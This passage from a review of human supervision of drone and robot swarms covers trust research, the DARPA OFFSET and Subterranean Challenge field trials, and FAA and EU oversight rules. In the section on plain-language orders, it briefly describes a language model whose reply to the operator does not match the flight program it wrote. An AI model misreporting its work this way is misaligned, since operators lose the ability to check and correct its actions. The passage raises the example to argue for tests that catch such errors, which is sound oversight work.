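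The study did not compare the table with ordinary screens, so it cannot show that the table improved anything. Such a comparison would be valuable because designers of most multi-drone systems focus more on what the drones can do than on how easy the systems are to use, as Xu and colleagues note, citing Amy Hocraffer and Chang Nam's 2017 meta-analysis of swarm interfaces.

### Trust and reliance

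An operator who knows exactly what a drone is doing may still use it badly by trusting it too much or too little. In pooled experiments on trust in automation, the machine's characteristics and the person's each appeared to affect trust by about half a standard deviation. In correlational studies, trust was more closely linked to the machine's characteristics (a correlation of 0.41) than to the person's (0.16). There were too few results to estimate the effect of the surroundings, which makes the findings harder to apply to conditions such as a night search in bad weather.

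A designer can choose how much a machine decides for itself. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four arrangements for simulated surveillance with several drones: doing the work manually, receiving advice, approving the drones' decisions, and vetoing them. Each participant tried all four. The researchers measured distrust with questionnaires and by counting the pictures participants took by hand.

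The analysis covered 41 people, more than half of whom had never operated a drone. It excluded six others because their trust or distrust was at least two standard deviations from the average. Removing extreme scores is common, but in a study of trust it removes the people most likely to follow a drone blindly or ignore it. The results are therefore more useful for understanding typical beginners than for helping an employer identify the operators who need the most attention.

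Earlier experiments give some reason to prefer approval to a veto. Rebensky and colleagues cite 2002 work by Heath Ruff and others in which people performed best when the automation required their consent. Manual control did not reduce their workload, and a higher level of automation left them too little involved. However, in 2004 research by David Biros and colleagues, people under heavy workload relied on automation even when they did not trust it. An operator who approves every request may be satisfied with the drones or may be too busy to disagree, and a log of approvals would not distinguish between the two.

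### When showing reasons helps

Transparency is how well a display shows what a machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of transparency with three levels. At the first level, the display shows the machine's goals and actions. The second level adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. Researchers can therefore test how much each addition helps.

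*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two experiments based on the model. More transparent displays could improve people's performance and help them match their trust to the software's reliability, without necessarily adding to their workload. Self-rated trust rose as the displays showed more information, but stopped rising when they also showed uncertainty. This is reasonable, since seeing that uncertainty should make people more cautious about some recommendations.

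*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes similar benefits in user tests of two systems, a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot and software that manages a mixed group of robotic vehicles. In another US Army test of transparency displays, however, scores on awareness questions did not differ significantly between versions, and trust rose in only one of the groups.

Higher trust is not evidence of better decisions. The task in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* is well suited to measuring decision quality separately from trust. Software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission of a group of unmanned vehicles, and participants worked with three levels of transparency. If the backup is sometimes the better plan, researchers can count how often people accept a good first choice and how often they reject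 a bad one.

Suppose the first choice is right in 60 of 100 missions. The invented figures below compare a display that gives no reasons with two that do.

| | Right plans accepted (of 60) | Wrong plans rejected (of 40) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Reasons that people can check | 54 | 32 | 86 |
| Reasons that only persuade | 57 | 10 | 67 |

Both displays that give reasons lead people to accept more of the right plans. The persuasive one also leads them to accept 30 wrong plans instead of 20, and their decisions are slightly worse overall. The persuasive display might still score higher on a trust questionnaire.

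Reasons are most useful when they expose an assumption that the operator can check against information the machine lacks. An operator who has just heard on the radio that a bridge is closed can reject a plan described as "Shortest route, assuming the bridge is open". Many transparency experiments create errors of this kind, in which the software has not allowed for a new order, fog or a vehicle that is low on fuel, so they test transparency under favourable conditions. "Person detected, 94 per cent confidence" gives the operator nothing to check except the picture. The number only adds reading for an operator who would have looked at the picture anyway, and it lets the software's mistakes through if the operator relies on it instead of looking. An operator with five seconds to decide also cannot use an explanation that takes ten to read.

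### Orders in plain language

With a large language model, an operator can type an order in ordinary words and get an explanation back the same way. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, considers it an open question whether the lumberjack effect persists, intensifies or changes with generative AI, because researchers established it with trained operators working on narrow tasks. The tasks in the 2014 meta-analysis were narrow, but most participants were students with limited practice. A drone crew that types its orders falls somewhere between trained operators on narrow tasks and untrained users of generative AI, because its members are trained and the job is limited, but the software has to interpret whatever they write.

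When an operator types an order such as "search the east bank and keep low", the machine takes over the choice of actions, and the meta-analysis found the sharpest trade-off at this boundary. Operators who draw a route make these choices themselves and are likely to remember them, while those who type an order have to check the software's route to see what the choices were.

Checking also reduces the time that typing saves. Suppose that drawing a route takes 60 seconds, typing an order takes 10 and checking the result on a map takes 30. Typing then saves 20 seconds per order if the operator checks and 50 if not. If the software misreads one order in 20 and a check catches four out of five mistakes, one order in 100 goes wrong with checking and five in 100 without it. In an experiment that measured only speed, an operator who skipped the check would appear to perform better.

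A fair test would include some orders that the software had misread and count how many of them operators caught before take-off. It should also compare two ways of reporting the software's plan, a written reply and a route drawn on the map. A language model can reply "I will search the east bank at 20 metres" when the flight program it has written stops halfway along the bank. Because the reply repeats the operator's own words, it may discourage them from looking further, whereas the map would show the gap. If operators catch as many mistakes from the written reply as from the map, crews could safely use whichever is faster.

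## Field exercises with real robots

Most of the machines in laboratory experiments exist only on a screen, and people may treat real ones differently. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compared 14 people who worked with real robots and 14 who worked with virtual ones. The two groups trusted their robots about equally. Workload was higher with the real robots by the final trial (0.70 against 0.58), but the difference across all trials was not significant. The groups differed more in how they described the robots. People with real robots, who had to hurry from room to room, described them as flawed tools, like cameras or pagers, while those with virtual robots described them as assistants or extensions of themselves. The groups were small, but people may be more willing to see a robot as a teammate when it exists only in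 software.

### OFFSET at Fort Campbell

The main field evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. Two industry teams each brought a swarm. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of the people who commanded one of the swarms, and concludes that a single person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

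The exercise was a mock raid. Small, cheap drones and ground rovers searched the town for clues to a target's location, then tried to reach it. Bluetooth beacons represented the robots' payloads, and printed square codes represented people, bombs and clues. A robot that came too close to a hostile code was out of action until a "medic" revived it.

The commander worked in a cold upstairs room with no view of the swarm. A virtual-reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander could turn and enlarge the model with one hand controller and select items with the other. Panels listed the orders in progress on the left and hazards on the right.

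Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases, such as gathering information, locating the target and securing it. The commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. For anything outside the plan, the commander could choose from a menu of tactics, such as surveying a building, surrounding it or exploring its interior. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams compares this to a quarterback in American football picking a play and adjusting it to the weather and the opposing team.

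Suppose that a clue points to a building in the north-west corner. One order to survey it goes as follows:

1. The commander points at the building and opens a menu that lists whatever is near the cursor.
2. The commander selects the building and the "surveil" tactic. It is possible to name particular drones or a labelled group, or to leave the choice to the software.
3. The software looks for suitable drones nearby. The walls need forward-facing cameras and the roof needs a downward-facing one.
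4. Each drone plans its own route, climbs above the rooftops, flies to the building and descends to read the codes on it. A symbol on the map links the order to its drones.
5. The codes they recognise appear on the map as icons, and a sound announces the important ones. If a battery runs low, the software can send a replacement drone. If a drone stays blocked for long, the commander can "nudge" it, which makes it climb and plan a new route.
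6. When the survey is complete, the symbol disappears and the drones fly back to the launch area. If it fails, a synthetic voice announces the failure.

A teammate often decided which tactic to use and where, and the commander turned that decision into an order.

### The workload estimate

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded how fast, how loudly and at what pitch they spoke. A meter measured noise in the room. Software took these signals in 30-second windows and calculated their averages and trends. Neural networks then turned them into separate estimates of cognitive, physical, speech and auditory workload. A fifth component, visual workload, requires an eye tracker, which did not fit under the headset, so the researchers used an average value from an earlier model. The overall score was

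score = 100 × (measured components + average values for missing ones) / 70.4

where 70.4 is the highest total in that earlier model. A score of 25 or less counted as underload and 60 or more as overload.

The software produced a score every five seconds. Of the 12,181 usable scores, covering about 17 hours, 377 were in overload, or roughly half an hour. That is 3.1 per cent of usable scores. Adams and colleagues report 3.2 per cent because they divided by the number of normal scores. Rain kept the team in a hotel conference room on 11 November, so 1,970 of the scores come from shifts with only simulated vehicles. The rest come from eight shifts of up to three and a half hours at the mock town.

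| Shift | Commander | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 November | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 November | A | 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16 November | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | B | 81 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 November, afternoon | A | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 November, morning | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 November, afternoon | A and B (only A measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

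Overload did not rise steadily with swarm size. Commander A was overloaded less often with 93 real vehicles than commander B was with 27. Over all the shifts at the town, 5.2 per cent of B's scores were in overload, compared with 0.7 per cent of A's. B also had the two hardest shifts, so the difference may be due to the shifts as much as to the commander.

On 16 November, official visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. B started the plan at 10:00, and drones were soon blocking one another over the launch area. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) is devoted to the problem of launching a large mixed swarm from a small space. A commander would usually have let the drones clear the blockage themselves, but B intervened early. In the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the scores were in overload, compared with 5 per cent for the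 rest of the shift. The highest score, 70, came while B was working out which drones were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their task or gone out of action. B's longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and also came while B was working out which vehicles were still active.

The longest overload of the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the next day, when almost the whole swarm was on the ground. The network that linked the vehicles to the command room kept failing, and B was trying to get orders through to simulated vehicles. Later in that shift, the wind gusted to 45 kilometres per hour. The team launched the swarm while B's display was not updating, and drones of the oldest model began to fall. Six minutes passed before B could start ordering them home. Commander A said "We were flying blind" about a similar problem on another shift, when vehicle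 positions were at least half a minute out of date.

Both commanders said that choosing vehicles one by one increased their workload. Commander A felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose, because it would assign real drones as readily as simulated ones, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety staff. Workload also rose while a commander prepared a tactic and fell once the commander issued it. Starting the prepared plan hardly changed workload. A designer who wants one person to supervise more drones should therefore focus on automatic vehicle selection and on showing clearly which vehicles are available.

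The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. On a scale adjusted to 100, their ratings averaged 33, while the sensor score averaged 47. The rating due at 12:40 on 17 November, during a peak, did not take place because of a distraction. Short peaks are easy to miss with ratings ten minutes apart, which is a good reason to use sensors in the field.

On the last afternoon, the commanders shared the swarm, and each took half of the team's area. Commander A said that this lowered the workload. Commander B found the workload higher, because they had to talk more and because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused something near the boundary. Only A wore the sensors, so the 0 per cent in the table doesn't cover B, who felt busier.

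### How far the "yes" goes

The two commanders had worked on the project since 2017, had helped develop the system, and used the interface for several hours a week. Their results are closer to what the best-prepared operators can achieve than to what a newly trained soldier or firefighter could. Two people are also too few to show how much operators vary.

They also had a crew who laid out the vehicles, watched for danger and changed drone batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Someone walked among the landed drones with a device that revived the ones out of action. The study supports the claim that one person can command the swarm, but not that one person can run the whole operation.

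The figure of 100 robots also needs qualification. On 16 November, B sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once, and 103 different vehicles over the shift, including simulated ones. Fewer were working at any one moment, because vehicles kept returning for batteries or going out of action. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* refers to up to 250 vehicles deployed simultaneously, but that was the size the system was designed for. The largest shift at Fort Campbell had 190 vehicles available, 50 of them simulated, and its two commanders sent out 110.

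The workload score could be too low or too high. Watching the display was a large part of the job, but the visual component was a fixed average, so the score could not rise when the display became crowded. Stress inflated the physical component by raising heart rate. At the start of the 16 November shift, B scored 61 for physical workload despite doing little physical work. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values around the average. The networks were trained on data from laboratory participants who supervised one simulated aircraft, and the thresholds also came from laboratory work. Changes within a shift, which match what the commanders were doing, are therefore more reliable than the overall 3 per cent. The absence of any underload is also weak evidence, because adding a constant for missing components makes it harder for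 a score to fall below 25.

The printed codes made the work easier than search and rescue would be, because software reads them with few mistakes, whereas software that looks for people in rubble raises false alarms that somebody has to check. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could add to the workload, and they expect that even a few live video feeds would. Murphy and Burke's staffing rule treats looking through the cameras as a separate job, and this exercise removed most of that job. The study also did not test situation awareness, so it cannot show how quickly a commander would notice a drone in trouble.

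Even so, the exercise shows that a well-trained commander can give group orders to dozens of real machines for hours, in high wind and with a failing network, without being overloaded for more than a few minutes at a time. No simulator study could have shown that. Adams calls the results a first step, not "a final solution".

Northrop Grumman's team used more vehicles at the same exercise but provided less evidence about the operator. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the team's operator used a mouse to draw symbols on a three-dimensional map, such as a circle to order drones to scan an area from above. One opening plan launched every available vehicle with only nine tactics. Unseen parts of the map were dark, and parts that the swarm had seen faded to magenta over 20 minutes, so the crew could tell where their information was out of date.

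By the end of the event, this team had 174 vehicles in use at once under a "single operator". But a separate commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer looked after the vehicles' condition, and an officer ran field operations. Another eight or nine people handled logistics, deployment and safety. Counting all of these people, there were about 14 vehicles per person. The rovers could not locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the swarm mostly did reconnaissance. Some vehicles stood idle when the operator had no suitable work for them. The team left a full user study for later.

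### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge tested human supervision with far fewer robots and much worse communications. Teams sent ground robots and drones into tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors. Radio signals do not travel far underground, so robots dropped relay beacons and returned towards the base to deliver their data. Once the robots had entered the course, only one person per team could communicate with them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes this rule as a way to limit human intervention and push teams towards more autonomy.

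The final took place in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. A team scored a point for reporting an object's type correctly and its position to within five metres. The 60-minute prize run had 40 objects and teams could submit only 45 reports, so somebody had to check the robots' detections before sending them.

Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, ran two wheeled and two four-legged robots. *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* (Biggie and Heckman, 2022) describes the human supervision as limited. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives a timeline of the team's prize run. The supervisor steered each of the four robots by remote control at launch and took control five more times, including to get one robot through fog. The supervisor's only other instructions were to drop two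 beacons and to send a robot home three times. For the rest of the hour, the supervisor watched video and checked and submitted reports, then spent the last five minutes looking through old pictures for missed objects. The team considered these few interventions crucial to its result.

The leading teams automated exploration and focused on making the supervisor's remaining work manageable. *CERBERUS* (2022) lists the supervisor's tasks in the earlier rounds as checking each robot's status, overriding its behaviour, requesting sensor data and approving or discarding detections. The team moved this work from several computers to one for the final. Another team, CoSTAR, aimed to reduce switching between applications, as *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) explains.

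CSIRO Data61, an Australian-led team, tied with CERBERUS for the top score and came second on a tie-break. Its robots shared maps, so one could explore a side tunnel that another had left. They also bid for tasks, and each task went to the robot in the best position to do it. Chen, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) designed an interface that let the supervisor influence this process without steering any robot, for instance by marking an area as a priority. Software on the robots tracked repeated sightings of the same object to reduce the number of reports.

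### What intervention was worth

Robinson, Williams and colleagues used the CSIRO system to measure how much the supervisor contributed in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). They first analysed four one-hour runs in caves in Queensland. The operator used remote control for 3.6 per cent of the time, usually to send robots to new areas. This led the team to find two of the 16 objects it reported correctly.

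Then they ran an experiment on an outdoor course with tunnels, ramps and dead ends. Two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, supervised three or four ground robots in 12 half-hour runs. In half the runs, they could intervene as they liked. In the other half, they could only check and submit the robots' finds. The table shows how many of the 16 objects were found in time in each pair of runs.

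| Pair of runs | Operator could intervene | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which apparently includes two objects classified after time ran out in the fourth pair. With either total, most of the benefit came from the third pair. An obstacle had left a narrow gap on that course, and robots exploring alone covered little new ground beyond it, but with an operator's help they got through. In three of the six pairs, intervention made no difference to the score. A person contributes little on most runs and a great deal when the robots get stuck, a pattern that an average would hide.

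The operators used remote control for only about two minutes of a half-hour run, but they influenced much more of it. When they could intervene, the robots spent 70 per cent of the time on tasks or in areas that the operator had chosen, and only 12 per cent exploring entirely by themselves. The operators rated these runs as significantly more demanding, mentally and physically.

Directing the robots also delayed operators in checking what the robots found. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a detection when they could intervene, and 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not. In the first run, a robot detected the mannequin "survivor" after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the detection for another ten minutes and submitted it almost three minutes after that. The experiment awarded no points for speed, so operators had little reason to hurry. The order of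 the runs may also have exaggerated the difference, because each operator could intervene in the first run on a course but not in the second, when they already knew the course. In a real rescue, though, a survivor would have waited while the operator directed three robots. At Fort Campbell, commanders had many more machines but did not have to check a queue of pictures like this.

Safety staff made two emergency stops in the runs with intervention and recorded three safety events in the runs without it. Five events are too few to show that intervention made the robots safer, though Robinson and colleagues present the difference as a reduction of about a third.

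Watching the robots explore alone gave the operators more confidence in them, and they planned to intervene less, although the robots' choices still did not always make sense to them. One operator recalled an earlier intervention that had done more harm than good. Such runs could help train operators who take over too readily. But a crew that watched only the first and last pairs might learn to leave the robots alone, which would have halved its finds in the third pair.

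## Police, delivery and inspection fleets, and the rules they fly under

Police forces, delivery companies and electricity utilities now fly drones every day from docks and small launch sites. Their operators work in a control room that may be far from all of these sites. Most of their shifts are uneventful, and they handle calls or orders as they arrive, unlike the commanders at Fort Campbell, who had a plan for each mission and a ground crew to change batteries.

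### Inside a remote operations centre

US police use the term "drone as first responder" for sending a drone to an emergency call, where it often arrives before any officer. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an article that the drone manufacturer Skydio paid the website Police1 to publish, describes how one pilot can run several of these flights. Because the article is advertising, its safety claims are weak evidence, but it is specific about the screen and the division of work.

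When a call comes in, the pilot picks a destination and launches a drone from its dock. Software plans and flies a route around hills and buildings, within height limits set by the police force. The pilot's map shows every drone, the boundaries they must not cross, and any nearby crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by radio (ADS-B). Each airborne drone has a panel with live video, flight controls, readings and alerts. The pilot can switch between drones with one click and steer by hand if necessary.

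The software handles several problems without the pilot. A drone with a low battery or a lost connection returns by itself. If it can't get into its dock, it lands at a site chosen in advance, and if it loses control, it opens a parachute. The pilot has to decide where to point the camera, whether the man in the picture is the one the caller described, and what to do about a helicopter flying low across the area. If a helicopter appears, the pilot can order all the drones to pause, descend or return with a single click. Otherwise, four drones that needed to descend at once would create four requests in a queue. But a drone nowhere near the helicopter gets the same order and may lose sight of the person it was following.

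During long incidents, one drone has to relieve another. If a drone can fly for 30 minutes and the scene is three minutes from its dock, it can watch for at most 24 minutes, so two hours of continuous video takes five flights and four changes of drone. The software can fly both drones to and from the scene, but the pilot has to find the person being watched in the second drone's video before letting the first leave. Some of the four drones a pilot may fly are therefore likely to be flying to or from an incident that another drone is watching.

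Handing the flights to another pilot takes more care, because the new pilot has to learn what each drone is doing and why. If that takes 30 seconds per drone, the outgoing pilot needs to stay two minutes to hand over four drones, and longer if one of them is in a chase.

Murphy and Burke's staffing rule would assign nine people to four camera drones. The police arrangement uses one pilot, partly because software flies the drones and partly because other people, such as officers on their way to the call, can also watch the video. But if nobody else is watching and two calls are urgent at once, the pilot has the same problem as the supervisors in the Subterranean Challenge experiment, who left finds unexamined while they directed robots.

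Inspection is easier to share among several drones. In Skydio's example, one pilot starts up to four pre-programmed inspections, at one site or several, and supervises their progress. Most of the work of reviewing images happens outside the flight, since someone can examine the pictures of a pylon the next day.

Pilots at a delivery centre have even less to do. At Wing, the company whose pilots Adams and colleagues tested, pilots don't pick destinations or watch a camera for a suspect, and their main decision is whether to pause departures for the whole fleet. A police pilot with four drones may therefore be busier than a delivery pilot with dozens, so a drone-to-pilot ratio approved for one job is a poor guide to the other.

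### One pilot to four drones

Part 107, the US rule for small commercial drones, makes a certified remote pilot responsible for each flight. The pilot must keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time. Flying beyond sight or flying several drones at once requires a waiver from the FAA. Police forces, as public agencies, can also fly under Part 91, the general rules for aircraft, which has its own waivers.

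According to Skydio, the FAA gave the Las Vegas police approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four of the company's X10 drones. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. In the spring, the FAA set up a quicker process for public safety organisations and approved 12 more, including the police in New York City, San Francisco, Omaha and Oklahoma City. Skydio also says that more than 1,100 public safety organisations hold waivers for remote flights with a single drone, so only about one per cent of them had approval for one pilot to oversee four.

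The conditions build on those for single drones. The drones typically stay within 200 feet (about 60 metres) of the ground or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, and the pilot's display must receive ADS-B. These rules reduce the pilot's workload as well as the risk of collision. Avoiding other traffic hurt performance in Adams's simulation with four aircraft, and drones that stay within these limits encounter little traffic. But ADS-B shows only aircraft that broadcast, so a low helicopter with no transmitter would not appear on the map.

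According to Skydio, the FAA asks applicants how one pilot can supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. Skydio's answer is its autonomy software and display, but the company gives no figures for how quickly a pilot steering one drone notices an alert on another. That measurement would best support its answer.

Parcel companies have flown under different rules, mainly Part 135, which also covers small airlines. The FAA's strategy document *Drone Normalization* (2026) reports seven certified drone operators under that part. The FAA grants these certificates and exemptions to individual companies and sets each company's conditions separately. Wing's pilots watched 76 drones in the simulator, which shows what the job might allow, but the experiment does not authorize a company to fly that many.

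### From the pilot to the organisation

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a new set of rules to make flight beyond visual line of sight routine (FAA, 2025). It would cover delivery, farming, surveying, public safety and several other uses, mostly below 400 feet. The largest change for the people involved is that the organisation, rather than an individual pilot, would have the main duty to keep flights safe and legal. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls this a corporate responsibility model.

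The organisation would have to fill two positions, neither of which would require a pilot certificate. The operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security and for making sure everyone is trained. The flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and, in the words of the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary".

The proposal would put more responsibility on the company, which makes some of the decisions that determine whether supervision works. If a coordinator missed an alert because four others sounded in the same minute, investigators would start with the company, which chose the display, the shift pattern and the number of aircraft, rather than with the pilot in command, who is the first to answer for a flight under Part 107. A possible drawback is that a certified pilot has a personal duty to refuse an unsafe flight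 and a certificate to lose, whereas a coordinator's standing to object would depend more on the employer.

Police forces might not move to the new system. Pilot Institute, a training company, says the proposed permits for "civic interest" flights, which include emergency response, are not meant to replace the authorisations that public agencies already use. Commercial operators would have less choice. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that the FAA would stop issuing new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, and that drone associations complained that the proposal gave existing waiver holders no clear way to move to the new system.

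The rule missed the April 2026 deadline set by an executive order, and the law now requires the final version by 7 December 2026. AVweb (2026) reported on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July, and the FAA had still not published it by 5 December. The details could change, although the FAA's January 2026 notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, reopened comments only on how drones and crewed aircraft avoid each other, covering electronic position signals and right of way but not the coordinator's duties.

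### What a flight coordinator could do

A coordinator would give high-level commands through a simplified display and would not fly by hand. Operators objected strongly, arguing, according to DLA Piper, that this removes human intervention as a last line of defence and would stop operations that depend on skilled pilots. Under Part 108, for example, a utility could not have a pilot steer a drone by hand around a damaged tower.

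Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" suggests that the FAA has good reason to remove manual controls, since someone who almost never steers is a poor backup. But removing them makes steering "autonomous" under the FAA's own framework, with no pilot to take over. Pilot Institute describes corresponding requirements, under which an aircraft would have to remain stable in bad weather and after equipment failures. Whether manual control is worth keeping depends on how often a person could save an aircraft that the software could not, and how often a person would crash one that the software could have saved, but neither figure is public.

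Software would also take over much of the traffic management. Before take-off, the company would share each flight's planned route and times so that software could find conflicts with other drones' plans (strategic deconfliction). In flight, software would check that the drone kept to its plan and steer it away from crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. The company could run these services itself or buy them from a supplier. The FAA would require a report whenever a service failed, which is sensible because a failure could affect every aircraft a coordinator had in the air at once.

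Coordinators would know little about aircraft that broadcast nothing. Outside busy airspace, the proposal would require those aircraft to give way to drones in some circumstances. But it would also bar drones from broadcasting by ADS-B, so the pilot who had to give way might not see the drone either. Pilots' associations, balloonists and crop sprayers objected to this, and AVweb mentions a later US Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. A coordinator in a distant control room could do little about a conflict that didn't appear on the display and that the other pilot hadn't noticed.

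A coordinator would need only five hours of supervised experience with the particular drone model, and another five in every 12 months. DroneXL (2025) reports Pilot Institute's objection that airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, need 200 hours of training and a certificate, while coordinators would face no comparable test. Duquette, a former dispatcher, makes the same comparison in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* and adds that coordinators would only have to be "familiar" with airspace restrictions, with no standard for proving it.

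The comparison with dispatchers is fair, and if anything it understates the proposal's weakness, since a dispatcher works with a trained crew on board who can also notice a mistake. The proposal looks better when coordinators are compared with Part 107 pilots, who pass a written test but never have to show an examiner that they can fly. Five supervised hours on the right aircraft is therefore, in one respect, more than the current rule requires.

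Even in five hours, a trainee is unlikely to see a rare fault. If a drone model has a serious fault once in every 1,000 flight hours, a trainee who supervises one aircraft for five hours has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing it happen. With 20 aircraft, the chance rises to about 10 per cent. Coordinators who don't practise handling such faults in a simulator would probably encounter them for the first time on shift.

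Working hours would also be limited to 14 a day and 50 a week, with ten hours' continuous rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. A company would need at least four people to staff one coordinator's position around the clock. These limits are much looser than the vigilance research would suggest, since a 14-hour day is long enough for three of the sessions in which Cummings's volunteers lost focus. A company following the research would rotate people between the screen and other work well before they reached the legal limit.

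### How many aircraft per person

The proposal sets no fixed limit on aircraft per coordinator. Section 108.210(b) would bar a company from giving a coordinator more aircraft than that person can handle safely in both normal conditions and emergencies, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's guide to the proposal (Nilsson, 2025). The manufacturer's manual would include a ratio of aircraft to coordinators, and the FAA says it would evaluate case by case any plans to fly several drones.

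The words about emergencies matter most. In the earlier example, one person can manage 20 drones on an ordinary day but can help only five in time if they all need it at once, so a company that tested its ratio only on ordinary days could assign each person four times too many drones. A coordinator could oversee a large fleet if the emergency tested is a single failed motor, but a much smaller one if it is a sudden storm or a citywide network failure, unless the drones could all land safely without help.

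The proposal limits how many aircraft an organisation may have active under one permit, the simpler of the two kinds of approval. These limits are easy to mistake for ratios of aircraft to coordinators. The last two columns of this table show how many coordinators a fleet at each limit would need at two possible ratios.

| Permit | Most aircraft active at once | Coordinators at 4 aircraft each | Coordinators at 20 aircraft each |
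|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 13 | 3 |
| Surveying and inspection | 25 | 7 | 2 |
| Civic interest | 25 | 7 | 2 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 3 | 1 |

A delivery company's wage bill would be five times as high at the lower ratio, so companies have a strong reason to argue for the higher one. Under the proposal, the manufacturer states the ratio and the delivery company, which may also be the manufacturer, assigns the aircraft. The FAA's review is then the only independent check before flights begin. Larger fleets and flights over denser populations would need a full certificate, for which the FAA would examine the operation more closely and require a formal safety management system.

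### Europe's levels and the AI Act

European drone rules are also based on risk. A flight beyond visual line of sight normally falls into the "specific" category. The operator assesses the risks, and a national aviation authority decides whether to authorise the flight. The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so neither the Las Vegas drones nor Wing's count as autonomous, however much they do by themselves.

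The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a separate scheme for AI in aviation in a 2024 concept paper. At level 1, the AI assists a person. Level 2 is "human-AI teaming" and has two parts. In cooperation (2A), the AI carries out tasks a person gives it to help achieve that person's goal. In collaboration (2B), the person and the AI work on a problem together, share an understanding of the situation and can reassign tasks between them. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which people step in only when the system alerts them (3A) or not at all (3B).

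Under EASA's scheme, a police drone that plans its own route to a place the pilot has chosen is closest to level 2A, so it would count as teaming, although many researchers would call it a tool. A delivery drone whose pilot acts only on alerts is closer to 3A, which is outside teaming. The scheme treats supervisors less as teammates as their fleets do more by themselves. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for levels 1 and 2, but not for level 3, which the largest fleets are approaching.

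Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act is one of the few laws to name a finding from this field. A designer can put a warning about bias on the screen, but Article 14 does not set a test of whether the warning reduces operators' mistakes.

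The EU AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft equipment, including unmanned aircraft, to aviation law, which must take Article 14 into account when the EU next writes such rules. Article 14 can apply directly to other software on a drone, such as a police system that identifies people by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for police work. A control room with one pilot for four drones would then need more people to check a match than to fly the drones. The duties for such high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

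EASA's levels are therefore useful for describing a design, and Article 14 lists the abilities its supervisor should have. Neither specifies how many aircraft one person may supervise or how quickly that person must notice a fault.

### What an approval proves

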